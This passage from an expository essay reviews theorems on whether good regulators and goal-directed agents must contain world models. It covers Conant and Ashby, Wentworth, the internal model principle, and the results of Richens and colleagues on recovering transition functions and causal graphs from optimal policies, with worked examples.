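which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as outcomes become more varied. This is an odd measure of success, because a regulator that reliably produces a bad outcome also scores well. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives the example of a thermostat that keeps a room at 350°F.

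To illustrate the theorem, suppose a wine cellar has a hatch that a caretaker can open or shut each day. Frost, mild weather and heat are equally likely, and the cellar's temperature depends on the weather and whether the hatch is open.

| | Frost | Mild | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch open | Too cold | Right | Too warm |
| Hatch shut | Right | Right | Right |

A caretaker who shuts the hatch in hot weather but tosses a coin in frost and in mild weather will find the cellar too cold one day in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Always shutting the hatch in frost reduces the entropy to zero. Conant and Ashby prove more generally that if a regulator mixes two responses that lead to different outcomes from the same state, it can lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore mixes responses only when they lead to the same outcome,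 as they do in mild weather. Conant and Ashby call such mixing unnecessarily complex and remove it by choosing one of the responses. The theorem establishes only that the resulting regulator's response is a function of the system's state, R = h(S).

Instead of tossing a coin in mild weather, the caretaker can either open the hatch whenever the weather is mild or leave it shut all year. Both rules are optimal, and both are functions of the weather, because a function may give the same value for every input. By the theorem's standard, the permanently shut hatch is a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather by looking at it. Harwood raises this possibility and thinks it isn't sensible to call such a regulator a model.

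Conant and Ashby claim much more than this in their summary. They describe the best and simplest regulator as "isomorphic" with the system, which suggests a part-by-part correspondence, but a function can give the same output for every state. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) points out that a regulator that just copied its input would then count as a model. He calls Conant and Ashby's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper.

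Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the original proof leaves out good regulators that are unnecessarily complex. They prove a version that covers every good regulator, using a notion of a model close to Biehl and Virgo's, in which an observer reads the regulator's internal states as beliefs. Each internal state stands for the belief that the environment is in one of the states from which things will go well indefinitely if the regulator is in that internal state. For a detective who eliminates suspects, these beliefs would reflect real knowledge, but a doorstop also gets a belief, which never changes because the doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues accept that such a model is trivial, and say that an observer imposes the model on the system from outside.

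### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth looked for conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. In his version, the regulator receives information at two different times and has to remember something in between. Suppose the householder reads the barometer at breakfast but decides what to do at noon, when it is out of sight. A high needle means a 0.05 probability of a storm, a middling one means 0.3 and a low one means 0.7. If the only decision is whether to take an umbrella, which is worthwhile above 0.2, the householder only has to remember "take it" or "leave it". Now suppose the noon decision might instead be whether to hang out the washing, which is worthwhile below 0.5. The umbrella is worth taking after either a middling or a low reading, but the washing is worth hanging out after only the middling one of those two, so the householder now has to remember which of the three readings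 it was.

Wentworth's theorem generalises this. The regulator must choose optimally and store as little information as it can while doing so. The later information must also determine which of many decision problems the regulator faces, with enough variety that any two different sets of probabilities for the state of the world call for different choices in at least one problem. Under these conditions, the contents of the memory correspond one-to-one to the sets of probabilities that the readings imply.

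This is an improvement, because the memory is an internal state that carries the probabilities and affects what the regulator does. But it need not represent causes. The householder could remember the right probability of a storm while believing that the needle brings the storm. The theorem also assumes that the regulator keeps its memory as small as possible, and a householder with memory to spare could remember exactly where the needle stood. Most importantly for a system with a single goal, the regulator has to remember all the probabilities because it doesn't know which decision it will face. If the decision is always whether to take the umbrella, remembering one yes-or-no answer is enough.

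### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby preferred regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance before it does any harm. When icy air blows over a cow, for example, nerves in its skin trigger a response before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby considered it primitive to wait for an error, but an ordinary room thermostat does so, since it senses the room's temperature and not the weather outside. In the discussion under Harwood's explanation, Richard Kennaway objects that the good regulator theorem therefore does not apply to thermostats. The internal model principle, from Francis and Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (1976), is about controllers that work from the error.

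Suppose a car's cruise control has to maintain 100 km/h up a long, steady slope, which takes 10 extra units of throttle. If it adds 5 units for every km/h below 100, the car settles at about 98 km/h, because at exactly 100 there would be no extra throttle. Adding 50 units per km/h reduces the shortfall to about 0.2 km/h but can't eliminate it. Engineers solve this with an integrator, which keeps a running total of the error and sets the throttle according to that total. The total grows while the car is too slow. When the car reaches 100 km/h, the error is zero and the total stops changing, so the extra 10 units of throttle stay on.

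The integrator works because the slope is constant and a running total also stays constant when nothing is added to it. If the disturbance rose and fell in a fixed rhythm, like waves rocking a ship, the controller would need a part that could oscillate in the same rhythm. In general, a controller of this type can cancel every disturbance of a certain kind exactly only if it can generate the counteracting signal itself, because it gets no further guidance from outside once the error is zero. The part that generates this signal is the "internal model".

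This model contains very little. The integrator can't distinguish the slope from a headwind that requires the same throttle, because both lead to the same total. It also doesn't predict how the car will respond to the throttle. The engineer has to know that more throttle makes the car go faster, since otherwise the feedback could make the error worse. Even bacteria can have an internal model in this sense. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of *E. coli*, which can find its way towards a chemical only because it adapts to sudden changes in the chemical's concentration.

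The principle also rests on strong assumptions. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states a general version for systems with finitely many states. He assumes that the whole arrangement settles down from any starting point, and that regulation is then perfect. While there is no error, the controller's next state must depend only on its present state. Any two different states of the outside system must also eventually affect the controller differently. Wonham proves that the controller then contains a faithful copy of the outside system's dynamics. He also argues that a controller must use error feedback to keep regulation perfect when the details of the equipment and the disturbance vary. A fixed throttle setting might hold a car at 100 km/h on one slope, but not after another passenger got in.

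Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that many real controllers do not meet these conditions. A controller that has to keep a noisy system within a margin of error must keep reacting to the noise, so it never runs by itself. Another difficulty is deciding which outside states count as different. *The Internal Model Principle*, an informal explanation of Wonham's proof, suggests treating two states as the same if the difference between them never affects the controller. The controller's model is then only as detailed as its responses are varied, so the cellar hatch that stays shut all year models a world with only one state.

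### How much the best policy reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer can learn about an environment from the best policy for a single goal. The environment has n states and m actions, with a probability for each state that an action might lead to. The policy is a table that lists one action for each state. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, where the reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. Suppose an observer starts out completely ignorant of the probabilities and then learns which policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues prove that the observer gains exactly

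I(environment; optimal policy) = n log₂ m bits

where one bit is the information that halves the range of possibilities. The result holds whether the system maximises its total reward over a limited time, its average reward in the long run, or a sum that gives less weight to later rewards.

For example, suppose a mouse lives in two rooms, one of which has cheese. Each room has a red lever and a blue lever, and each lever has its own probability of putting the mouse in the cheese room next. The best policy is to press the lever with the higher probability in each room, so it is one of four possible policies. An observer who learns that the best policy is "red in both rooms" can rule out three quarters of the possible environments, which is a gain of 2 bits. But the observer does not learn how much better the red levers are, because probabilities of 0.9 for red and 0.2 for blue lead to the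 same choice as 0.31 and 0.30.

The proof first shows that nearly every environment has exactly one best policy. Ties require an exact coincidence, such as two levers with equal probabilities, and environments like that make up a zero share of the total. The proof then shows that each of the mⁿ possible policies is best in an equal share of environments. If "red in both rooms" is best in an environment, swapping the effects of the two levers in the first room makes "blue in the first room, red in the second" best. This swap pairs every environment in which one of these policies is best with an environment in which the other is best, so the two shares are equal. The same method works for any two policies. Learning which policy is best therefore reduces the range of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which amounts to log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information.

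With 20 states and 5 actions, recording the best policy takes 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free transition probabilities. The last factor is 19 because the probabilities of the 20 possible destinations must add to 1. Recording just one bit for each of these probabilities would take 1,900 bits. The gap is wider in larger environments. With 200 states and 5 actions, recording the policy takes 464 bits, and there are 199,000 free probabilities.

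The exact figure depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Harwood and colleagues assume that all environments are equally likely, although it is enough that relabelling the actions doesn't change the probabilities. If the observer already knew that the red levers were better, learning the best policy would add no information. No prior beliefs can raise the average gain above n log₂ m, because a table of this size can't hold more information than that.

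The proof also requires the system to see the complete state of the environment, always make the same choice in the same state, and be exactly optimal. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a nearly optimal policy reveals. It presumably reveals less, since a mouse could choose the 0.30 lever over the 0.31 lever and still be nearly optimal.

### Where the table came from

A machine can therefore pursue one goal perfectly using only a table with 20 entries. The table contains some causal information, because it lists the best action for each state, and that depends on what the actions do. But this is a small part of a causal model. The table does not show where any action leads, or which action would be best for a different goal.

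Such a table quickly becomes impractical for larger problems. A robot with 100 on-off sensors could distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, and no memory could hold a table with that many rows. A real robot would have to work out its responses from something more compact, and these proofs do not show whether it would have to include a causal model.

Even the small table's correct entries need explaining, because filling in all 20 at random would have only about a 1 in 95 trillion chance of producing the optimal policy. An engineer who knew all 1,900 probabilities could calculate the best policy and copy only the answers into the machine, in which case the engineer would have had the causal model.

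Conant and Ashby thought that successful regulation always implies that a model has been built, either deliberately or by gradually improving the regulator. But model-free learning could produce the same table by keeping a score for each action in each state and adjusting it after every attempt. This takes only 100 scores, which estimate how much reward will follow an action but don't predict the next state. Since nearly every environment has only one best policy, the engineer and the learning process would arrive at the same 20 entries. Nobody could tell which of them had produced the table by inspecting it or by watching the machine follow it.

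## Proofs about a system that can pursue many goals

A table with one action for each state is enough for a single goal. If a system takes instructions, the right action also depends on the instruction, so the system needs more information. Wentworth's householder also needed more information when the decision at noon could concern either the umbrella or the washing. Richens and colleagues study goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal as an input and act to achieve it. They prove that if such an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can calculate from its choices how its environment responds to each action.

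Richens and colleagues use a policy and its goals to find the world model. This is the reverse of planning, which uses a world model and a goal to find a policy.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

Suppose a robot replaces the mouse in the two rooms with red and blue levers, where each lever has its own probability of leading to the cheese room. The theorem covers any environment like this, with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities. The robot must always see which state it is in and be able to get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes irreversible events, so the theorem does not apply to a robot that can damage itself beyond repair.

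The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences, such as "press the red lever in the empty room, be in the cheese room at the next step, then eventually return to the empty room". The depth of a sequence is the number of sub-goals in it, which is three here. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to weigh the risk of a failed repair against the risk of not finding an engineer.

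The failure rate δ, a proportional form of regret, measures the system's competence. For every goal up to a given depth, the system's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.6 and δ is 0.1, the system must achieve it with probability at least 0.54. Unlike Savage's theorem, this condition does not assume that the system has consistent preferences.

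### A series of bets

Suppose the red lever in the empty room leads to the cheese room with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to learn this probability from the robot's policy. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. If it presses red first, at most k of its next ten presses of the red lever in the empty room must lead to the cheese room. If it presses blue first, more than k of those ten presses must lead there. The first press only commits the robot to one of the alternatives.

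After that, the robot can't influence how many of the ten presses succeed. Whenever it ends up in the cheese room it has to go back before trying again, but it can always get back eventually and there is no time limit. The number of successes therefore follows the binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
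| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Blue |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

The observer goes through the values of k and finds that the robot switches from blue to red at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.3. The robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.355, so it is partly luck that the estimate is exactly right. With 100 attempts, the robot would switch at k = 30, which narrows the range to 0.296 to 0.306.

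The observer only needs to know the robot's first press for each goal and never has to watch where the levers lead, so all the information about the levers comes from the policy. The observer recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

An imperfect robot may take the worse bet if its probability is at least (1 − δ) times that of the better one. With a failure rate of 0.2, the robot in the table still has to switch at k = 3. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. Richens and colleagues prove that in general

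|estimate − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where P is the true probability and n is the depth of the goals. Ten attempts make a depth of 21, because each attempt has one sub-goal for pressing the lever and one for where it leads, and the first press adds another.

For P = 0.3 and a faultless robot, the error is at most 0.14 with ten attempts and 0.05 with 100. The error is also at most 0.05 for a robot with a failure rate of 0.9 if it can handle goals with 1,000 attempts. Even such a poor robot stays within this limit because nearly all the bets are one-sided with so many attempts. For example, the probability of more than 330 successes in 1,000 is only about 0.02, so a robot that bet on this would achieve less than a tenth of the best possible success rate.

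The probabilities of rare outcomes are harder to recover. If a lever has a 0.01 probability of leading somewhere, the best bet for ten attempts is that it never will, so the observer's estimate is zero. The best bet changes only with at least 69 attempts. Richens and colleagues accept that a system limited to shorter goals does not have to learn about such outcomes.

### Recovering a model from imperfect systems

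Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained systems on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten systems for each amount of training. They then gave the systems simpler bets, which compare a run of successes with a run of failures, at depths of up to 600.

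Every system failed some goals completely, so the worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still worked well. With the deepest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for systems trained for 500 steps and 0.031 for those trained for 10,000. Richens and colleagues also found the greatest depth at which each system kept its average failure rate at or below 0.04. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth, as in the theorem.

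For a system with a given amount of training, increasing the depth of the goals eventually did little to reduce the error. For a system trained for 10,000 steps, the error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error probably came from the system itself, since it had estimated the probabilities from limited experience.

The systems in this experiment were model-based, in that each learned transition probabilities from its training data and used them to choose its bets. The observer's program had no access to these probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model the system already has, even when the system is far from perfect, but not that a system trained without a model would acquire one.

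### Goals for the very next step

The error bound is not useful for goals with a depth of one. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about myopic agents, which pursue goals only for the next step, such as "be in the cheese room after your next press". The theorem shows that even if a system is optimal for every goal of this kind, its policy cannot be used to bound any transition probability.

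To be optimal, the system only needs to know which action is most likely to lead to each possible set of target states. In a world where all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, so any policy is optimal, and the shared probabilities can have any value between 0 and 1. An observer who sees only the policy can't rule this world out.

The proof relies on ties between actions, but excluding ties would make little difference. One could shrink the differences between actions in the real environment almost to zero, and raise or lower the probabilities the actions share, without changing which actions are best.

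An observer can still learn from a myopic policy which action is better. If the robot presses red when told to be in the cheese room next, then red is at least as likely as blue to take it there. The probabilities might be 0.9 for red and 0.2 for blue, or 0.02 and 0.01. Each probability on its own could have any value, but the observer can rule out every pair in which blue's is higher. The theorem concerns bounds on single probabilities, so it is compatible with the result of Harwood and colleagues that the best policy for one goal carries n log₂ m bits about the environment.

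This is causal information because it compares the effects of actions. But it is much less than a causal model, which would have to predict what would happen if the robot pressed a lever. The myopic robot's policy doesn't even show whether pressing red usually works.

Many everyday goals fall outside both theorems. "Get to the cheese room eventually" has a depth of one, but it isn't limited to the next step. With no time limit, a robot that presses levers at random is certain to achieve it, so success at goals like this requires no knowledge of the levers. In the bets, by contrast, the robot can fail permanently by choosing the wrong alternative.

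### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the system always makes the same choice in the same situation and sees the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

A system that chooses at random can still reveal the probabilities, provided its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot could toss a coin to decide each bet and win half the time, whatever the levers did. Since the best possible success rate is at most 1, its failure rate would never exceed one half, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the robot has to favour the better alternative whenever the odds are uneven enough, and the observer looks for the point where its preference changes. The guarantee is weaker than for a system that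 doesn't randomise. For P = 0.3, 100 attempts and a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most 0.08, compared with 0.05 in the original theorem.

The result also holds if the robot can't see which room it is in, or anything at all. Such a robot can still win its bets by pressing levers at random after the first press. Eventually it will have pressed the red lever in the empty room ten times, and the chance of each success is the same as for a robot that can see. Only the first decision needs any knowledge, because the robot has to know which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes points out that the robot could achieve its goal without ever finding out that it had.

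So the required knowledge is narrow, since the robot has to judge the odds correctly but doesn't have to be able to find its way around. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than quick success, because moving at random would then no longer be optimal. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the actual rooms. If the instructions mentioned only what the robot observes, a robot that observed nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the levers. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav aim to recover a model of what the system will observe, and they assume that someone can repeatedly reset the environment to probe the system again.

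Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the system has to handle. He replaces the original bets, which have many alternatives because three successes in ten attempts can come in 120 orders, with bets on either a run of successes or a run of failures. Suppose the robot prefers trying for two successes in a row to trying for seven failures in a row, but prefers trying for six failures in a row to trying for two successes in a row. Then P² is greater than (1 − P)⁷ and less than (1 − P)⁶, so P lies between about 0.295 and 0.318. Cifuentes proves that the error from such bets shrinks roughly as (log n)/n as the runs get longer. This version requires a system that doesn't randomise, and if the system isn't perfect, the proof again assumes a failure rate below one half.

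### Average performance, memory and counterfactuals

The systems in the experiment had low average failure rates but failed some goals completely. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a theorem that covers such systems. The theorem allows a system to choose randomly and places a limit only on its average failure rate over all the bets. The environment must still be fully visible and unchanging, and every state must be reachable from every other.

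The proof starts from the cost of a wrong choice. If one alternative has probability ½ + m, the other has ½ − m, and the system picks the worse one with probability w, its failure rate on that bet is

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

In the table for the red lever, always choosing wrongly gives a failure rate of 0.38 at k = 2 and 0.97 at k = 0. A system with a low average failure rate must therefore get the one-sided bets right, but it may still get the nearly even ones wrong.

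Nayebi then bounds the average error in the recovered probabilities. One version of the bound, which counts bets as one-sided when m is at least 0.25, is 1.73/√N + 1.5 × (average failure rate), plus a term that shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of attempts. With 10,000 attempts and an average failure rate of 0.02, the bound is about 0.05. More attempts reduce the first term but not the second, because a system with a low average failure rate can still be badly wrong about a few levers. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, longer goals can make up for any failure rate below 1, because that rate applies to every goal.

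Nayebi also shows that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the observer recovers the probability of each next state given do(action), which is knowledge at the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. These probabilities still don't determine the direction of causation between two variables that change at the same moment.

The recovered figures are also not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose someone secretly tosses a coin before each press. In one building, both levers lead to the cheese room on heads and neither does on tails. In another, only the red lever leads there on heads and only the blue lever does on tails. Each lever works half the time in both buildings, so the same bets are best. But if the robot presses red and reaches the cheese room, blue would also have taken it there in the first building and not in the second. An observer can't work out which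 building the robot is in, even from a policy that is optimal for all the bets. The exception is an environment without chance, where knowing what each action does is enough to know what it would have done.

For environments that the system can only partly observe, Nayebi uses direct bets on future observations. The system predicts whether an event will occur after a given series of actions, and succeeds if it is right. A low average failure rate again means that it usually picks the more likely outcome when the odds are uneven. But its answers don't reveal the odds, because "yes" is the best answer whether the event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9.

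Comparing the event with lotteries solves this. If the system would rather bet on the event than on a lottery with a 0.55 chance of winning, but would rather bet on a lottery with a 0.65 chance than on the event, it treats the event's probability as between 0.55 and 0.65. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05 under Nayebi's bound.

Such bets can also show that a system needs memory. Suppose a lamp's colour indicates which of two levers is more likely to work, and the robot then walks down a corridor where it can't see the lamp. The left lever will work with probability 0.75 if the lamp was green and 0.25 if it was red. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases must bet on the left lever equally often after either colour. If the two colours are equally common, its average failure rate on this question is at least one third. Any robot that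 does better must remember something about the lamp.

Unlike Wentworth's theorem, this one does not assume that the memory is minimal. It only requires the system to distinguish histories that call for different answers, and Nayebi emphasises that no theorem of this kind can show that a system must make distinctions its tasks never test. The direct bets make the conclusion less surprising, because a system that answers questions about the future well must have some way of getting the answers. How much we can learn from the theorem about a working robot depends on whether the robot's ordinary tasks test the same distinctions.

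### Does the system have a model, and does it use it?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This follows for systems that meet their conditions, if a world model is information that an observer can recover. The conclusion doesn't rule out model-free training, since the model could be implicit. Zhu describes how a single network can learn both to predict and to act.

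Richens and colleagues note that they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses it for planning or anything else, and they make no deeper claim about what the system knows. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), uses a stronger verb than "contain", which fits the proof better.

A robot can be optimal on every bet by looking up its first press on a long card and then, as in Cifuentes's proof, acting at random. For the red lever in the empty room, the card lists the ten bets from k = 0 to k = 9, with "blue" written beside the first three and "red" beside the rest. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so 20,000 rows would cover all the ten-attempt bets. An observer can recover an approximate transition function from the robot,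 but the robot never predicts where a lever leads or compares the consequences of two actions.

The row where "blue" changes to "red" marks the probability, and somebody else could use that information to plan, so one could call the card a model in an unusual notation. The robot, however, uses each row for only one bet, so altering the row for k = 3 would change its choice for that bet and no other. If it instead worked out its choices from an internal estimate of 0.3, raising the estimate to 0.6 would change its choices for several bets at once, and for any other goal that depended on the lever. An experimenter who can change a system's internal states could look for this difference, but the observer in the theorem sees only the policy.

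The card works because the proof needs only a small set of the theorem's goals. Even with two rooms and two levers, the theorem covers 48 simple goals, 2,304 sequences of two of them, and 2²³⁰⁴ ways of offering such sequences as alternatives, a number with nearly 700 digits. Many of these goals are equivalent, but no card could list them all for a larger environment and longer sequences. Like the robot with 100 sensors, a system that did well on all of them would need something more compact than a card.

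A transition function is an obvious candidate for a compact way to choose well, because a system that has one can find a good policy for any goal. This argument from size is a better reason to expect that a system uses a model than the fact that a model can be recovered. But it isn't a proof, because nobody has shown that every compact method of choosing well must use a transition function. Real systems also don't have to do well on all these goals, and may need only rules that work for the goals they usually receive.

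Richens and colleagues add that a capable network's internal activity must encode the world model, because the policy depends on that activity. This is true of the activity across all goals taken together, but while the network works on a single goal, its activity only has to determine the next action. Someone who examined the activity during one bet might find the answer "red" but not the probability 0.3, which the observer obtained by comparing many answers. The rest of the information could be in the network's weights.

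Richens and colleagues object that changing a network's internal states to test whether it uses them risks circular reasoning, because a system would already need a causal world model to adapt correctly to such changes. But the experimenter doesn't have to assume that the system will adapt. The change may have no effect, or may affect only one task, as it would with the card. A positive result is therefore evidence about how the system works, which the recovery theorem can't provide.

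*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) uses experiments to illustrate why separate tests are needed for what information is available to a network, what information it stores, and how that information gets there. In one experiment, a network could obtain the same quantity from single images or from changes over time, and each source worked without the other. When both were available, the network relied on the images, even where losing the information from changes over time would have hurt its training score more. Vakalis could tell which source the network used only by removing each one from the trained network.

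In another experiment, the network's input contained a statistic that was worth only about 0.3% of its training score. Vakalis could not find the statistic in any of the internal states examined. When the network also had to predict the statistic, it learned to store that information. This agrees with Nayebi's point that a system has to keep only the information its tasks require.

All the proofs also assume that the environment's probabilities stay fixed. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* contrasts look-up tables, whose whole policy is set before they act, with idealised agents that model their environment as they act. The robot with the card is a look-up table. If someone rewired the red lever and told the robot, it would need a new card. A robot that calculated its bets from a model could change one probability and work out the new choices itself.

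## Proofs about a system that copes with changed surroundings

The proofs about many goals assume that the environment's probabilities never change. Richens and Everitt instead study a system with one goal in an environment that people keep changing. The system is told what has changed each time, and it has to choose well without practice under the new conditions. They prove that if its regret stays low under a wide enough range of changes, an observer can work out from its choices which variables in the environment influence which.

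### Learning about storms from umbrella choices

Suppose the householder scores 1 for the right choice about the umbrella and 0 for the wrong one, and the probability of a storm is 0.3. The barometer is covered, so the householder knows only this probability and does best to leave the umbrella at home.

An observer who doesn't know how common storms are now announces that someone will force a storm with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The probability of a storm becomes

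P(storm) = q + (1 − q) × 0.3

A householder who chooses optimally takes the umbrella once this exceeds one half, which happens at q = 2/7. The observer finds this switch point by announcing different values of q. If p is the unknown probability of a storm, then q + (1 − q)p = ½ at the switch point, so

p = (1 − 2q) / (2 − 2q) = (3/7) / (10/7) = 0.3

To find out whether the needle affects the weather, the observer also announces that someone has jammed the needle low. If storms move the needle, or if the pressure affects both, the jam doesn't change the probability of a storm, and the switch point stays at 2/7. If the needle affected storms, the jam would change that probability and the switch point would shift.

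Suppose the pressure is low on 40% of days, and the probability of a storm is 0.6 on those days and 0.1 on the others, or 0.3 overall. When a storm is already more likely than not, the observer has to force dry weather, rather than a storm, with probability q.

| Announced change | Probability of a storm | Weather forced with probability q | Switch point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | Storm | 2/7 |
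| Needle jammed low | 0.3 | Storm | 2/7 |
| Needle jammed high | 0.3 | Storm | 2/7 |
| Pressure forced low | 0.6 | Dry | 1/6 |
| Pressure forced high | 0.1 | Storm | 4/9 |

The switch point depends on the pressure but not on the needle, so the observer draws an arrow from pressure to storm and none from needle to storm. The three probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 also imply that the pressure is low on 40% of days. In larger problems, the observer works backwards in the same way from the utility to its causes, then to their causes. To separate direct causes from indirect ones, the observer changes one variable at a time and keeps all the others fixed.

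None of this shows what moves the needle. The householder doesn't need to know, because a covered needle affects neither the weather nor the householder's choice.

With the cover off, the householder can use the needle to decide whether to take the umbrella. Suppose the observer announces that, with probability 1 − q, someone will force low pressure and a storm but leave the needle free, and that, with probability q, someone will force dry weather and jam the needle low. A householder who then sees a low needle must judge which happened. If low pressure moves the needle down with probability a, taking the umbrella is better when (1 − q)a is greater than q. So if the householder stops taking the umbrella once q passes 9/19, a must be 0.9. If the same test with high pressure gives a different probability, the pressure influences the needle.

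### The three theorems

The theorems concern local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. For example, someone might jam the needle, make it read a fixed amount too low, or swap its high and low readings. Richens and Everitt leave out changes that make one variable depend on another. Making the pressure depend on the needle would create a loop if the needle already depends on the pressure, so an observer would need to know the graph to tell which of these changes are possible. They include mixtures, which apply different local interventions with stated probabilities, and they let the observer hide some of the system's observations.

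Let Σ be the set of all these mixtures, and let π_σ be the policy that the system follows when told of a change σ. According to Theorem 1, if π_σ is optimal for every σ in Σ, the policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility. "Upstream" includes variables that affect the utility only through the decision, as the uncovered needle does.

Theorem 2 allows for mistakes. Suppose that for every σ in Σ,

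E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | best policy under σ] − δ

where U is the utility and δ is the largest regret allowed. The observer can then recover approximate probabilities P′ that satisfy

|P′(v | direct causes of v) − P(v | direct causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable v upstream of the utility. The error limit γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

In the umbrella example, a householder with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between q = 0.25 and q = 0.32. The observer's estimate of the probability of a storm would then lie between 0.26 and 0.33. Doubling the regret to 0.1 would roughly double the error, giving estimates between 0.22 and 0.36. If jamming the needle raised the probability of a storm from 0.30 to 0.32, the observer could not distinguish this from the householder's mistakes. The method leaves out an arrow in such cases, so the recovered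 graph may lack weak causal relations but contains no false ones.

Theorem 3 proves the converse, that anyone with the causal model can calculate the best policy for any change to the environment and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the resulting regret is at most proportional to the error.

Theorems 1 and 2 require that no single policy is best in every environment, because otherwise the system could ignore all changes. They hold for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions require exact numerical coincidences. In one exception, a variable changes how widely the outcomes vary but not their average. The best decision then never depends on that variable, so an observer can't learn anything about it from the policies. The observer must also know the utility function and the list of variables in advance.

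Choices about an umbrella reveal even causal relations between variables that the householder never sees. Richens and Everitt compare their result with the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observations alone almost never settle every question about interventions. They show that answers to one kind of interventional question, which decision is best after a given change, are enough to settle all the others about the upstream variables. As Nayebi notes, these results, like the theorems on many goals, stop at the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, so they do not show that the system can answer counterfactual questions.

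### Testing the method on 1,000 environments

Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. In each, one of two hidden variables caused the other, and the agent had two options. In their illustration, the variables are two diseases that a doctor can treat but not observe directly, and the decision is whether to prescribe a painkiller. If one disease is cured, an observer can learn whether it was causing the other by seeing how the doctor's prescriptions change.

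Richens and Everitt tested the method on a simulated agent, without training a system. They calculated the best decision after each change, and the agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret limit. When this limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options before the change, the method still found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The error in the recovered probabilities seemed to grow more slowly than the regret.

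The simulation computed the agent's choices from the true causal model. The results therefore show that the recovery method tolerates mistakes, but they are not evidence that training would produce an agent with such a model.

### If nobody announces the change

A real householder often has to discover, without being told, that the needle is stuck. Richens and Everitt argue that being told about a change makes the task easier, because a system that copes without being told could ignore the announcement. Any knowledge a system needs to cope with announced changes is therefore also needed for unannounced ones.

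Richens and Everitt's conclusion that the system must already have learned a causal model holds only if the system adapts without retraining, using what it already knows and a description of the change. Suppose a householder knows nothing about causes but tries both options for several weeks after every change, then keeps whichever scored better. The final policies are optimal, so an observer could use them to recover the causal graph. But the householder didn't need to know the graph beforehand, because the trials in each new environment provided the missing information. Richens and Everitt's definition of an adaptive system covers this case, since it specifies which policy the system ends up with but not which data the policy came from.

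A causal model can still make retraining faster. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) compares two models of a cause X and its effect Y. The causal model stores P(X) and P(Y | X), while the reversed model stores P(Y) and P(X | Y). If someone changes how often each value of X occurs, only P(X) has to change in the causal model, but usually both distributions have to change in the reversed one. If each variable has ten possible values, the causal model has to relearn 9 free probabilities and the reversed model 99. The causal model adapts much faster after such a change, but this advantage depends on the intervention changing the cause.

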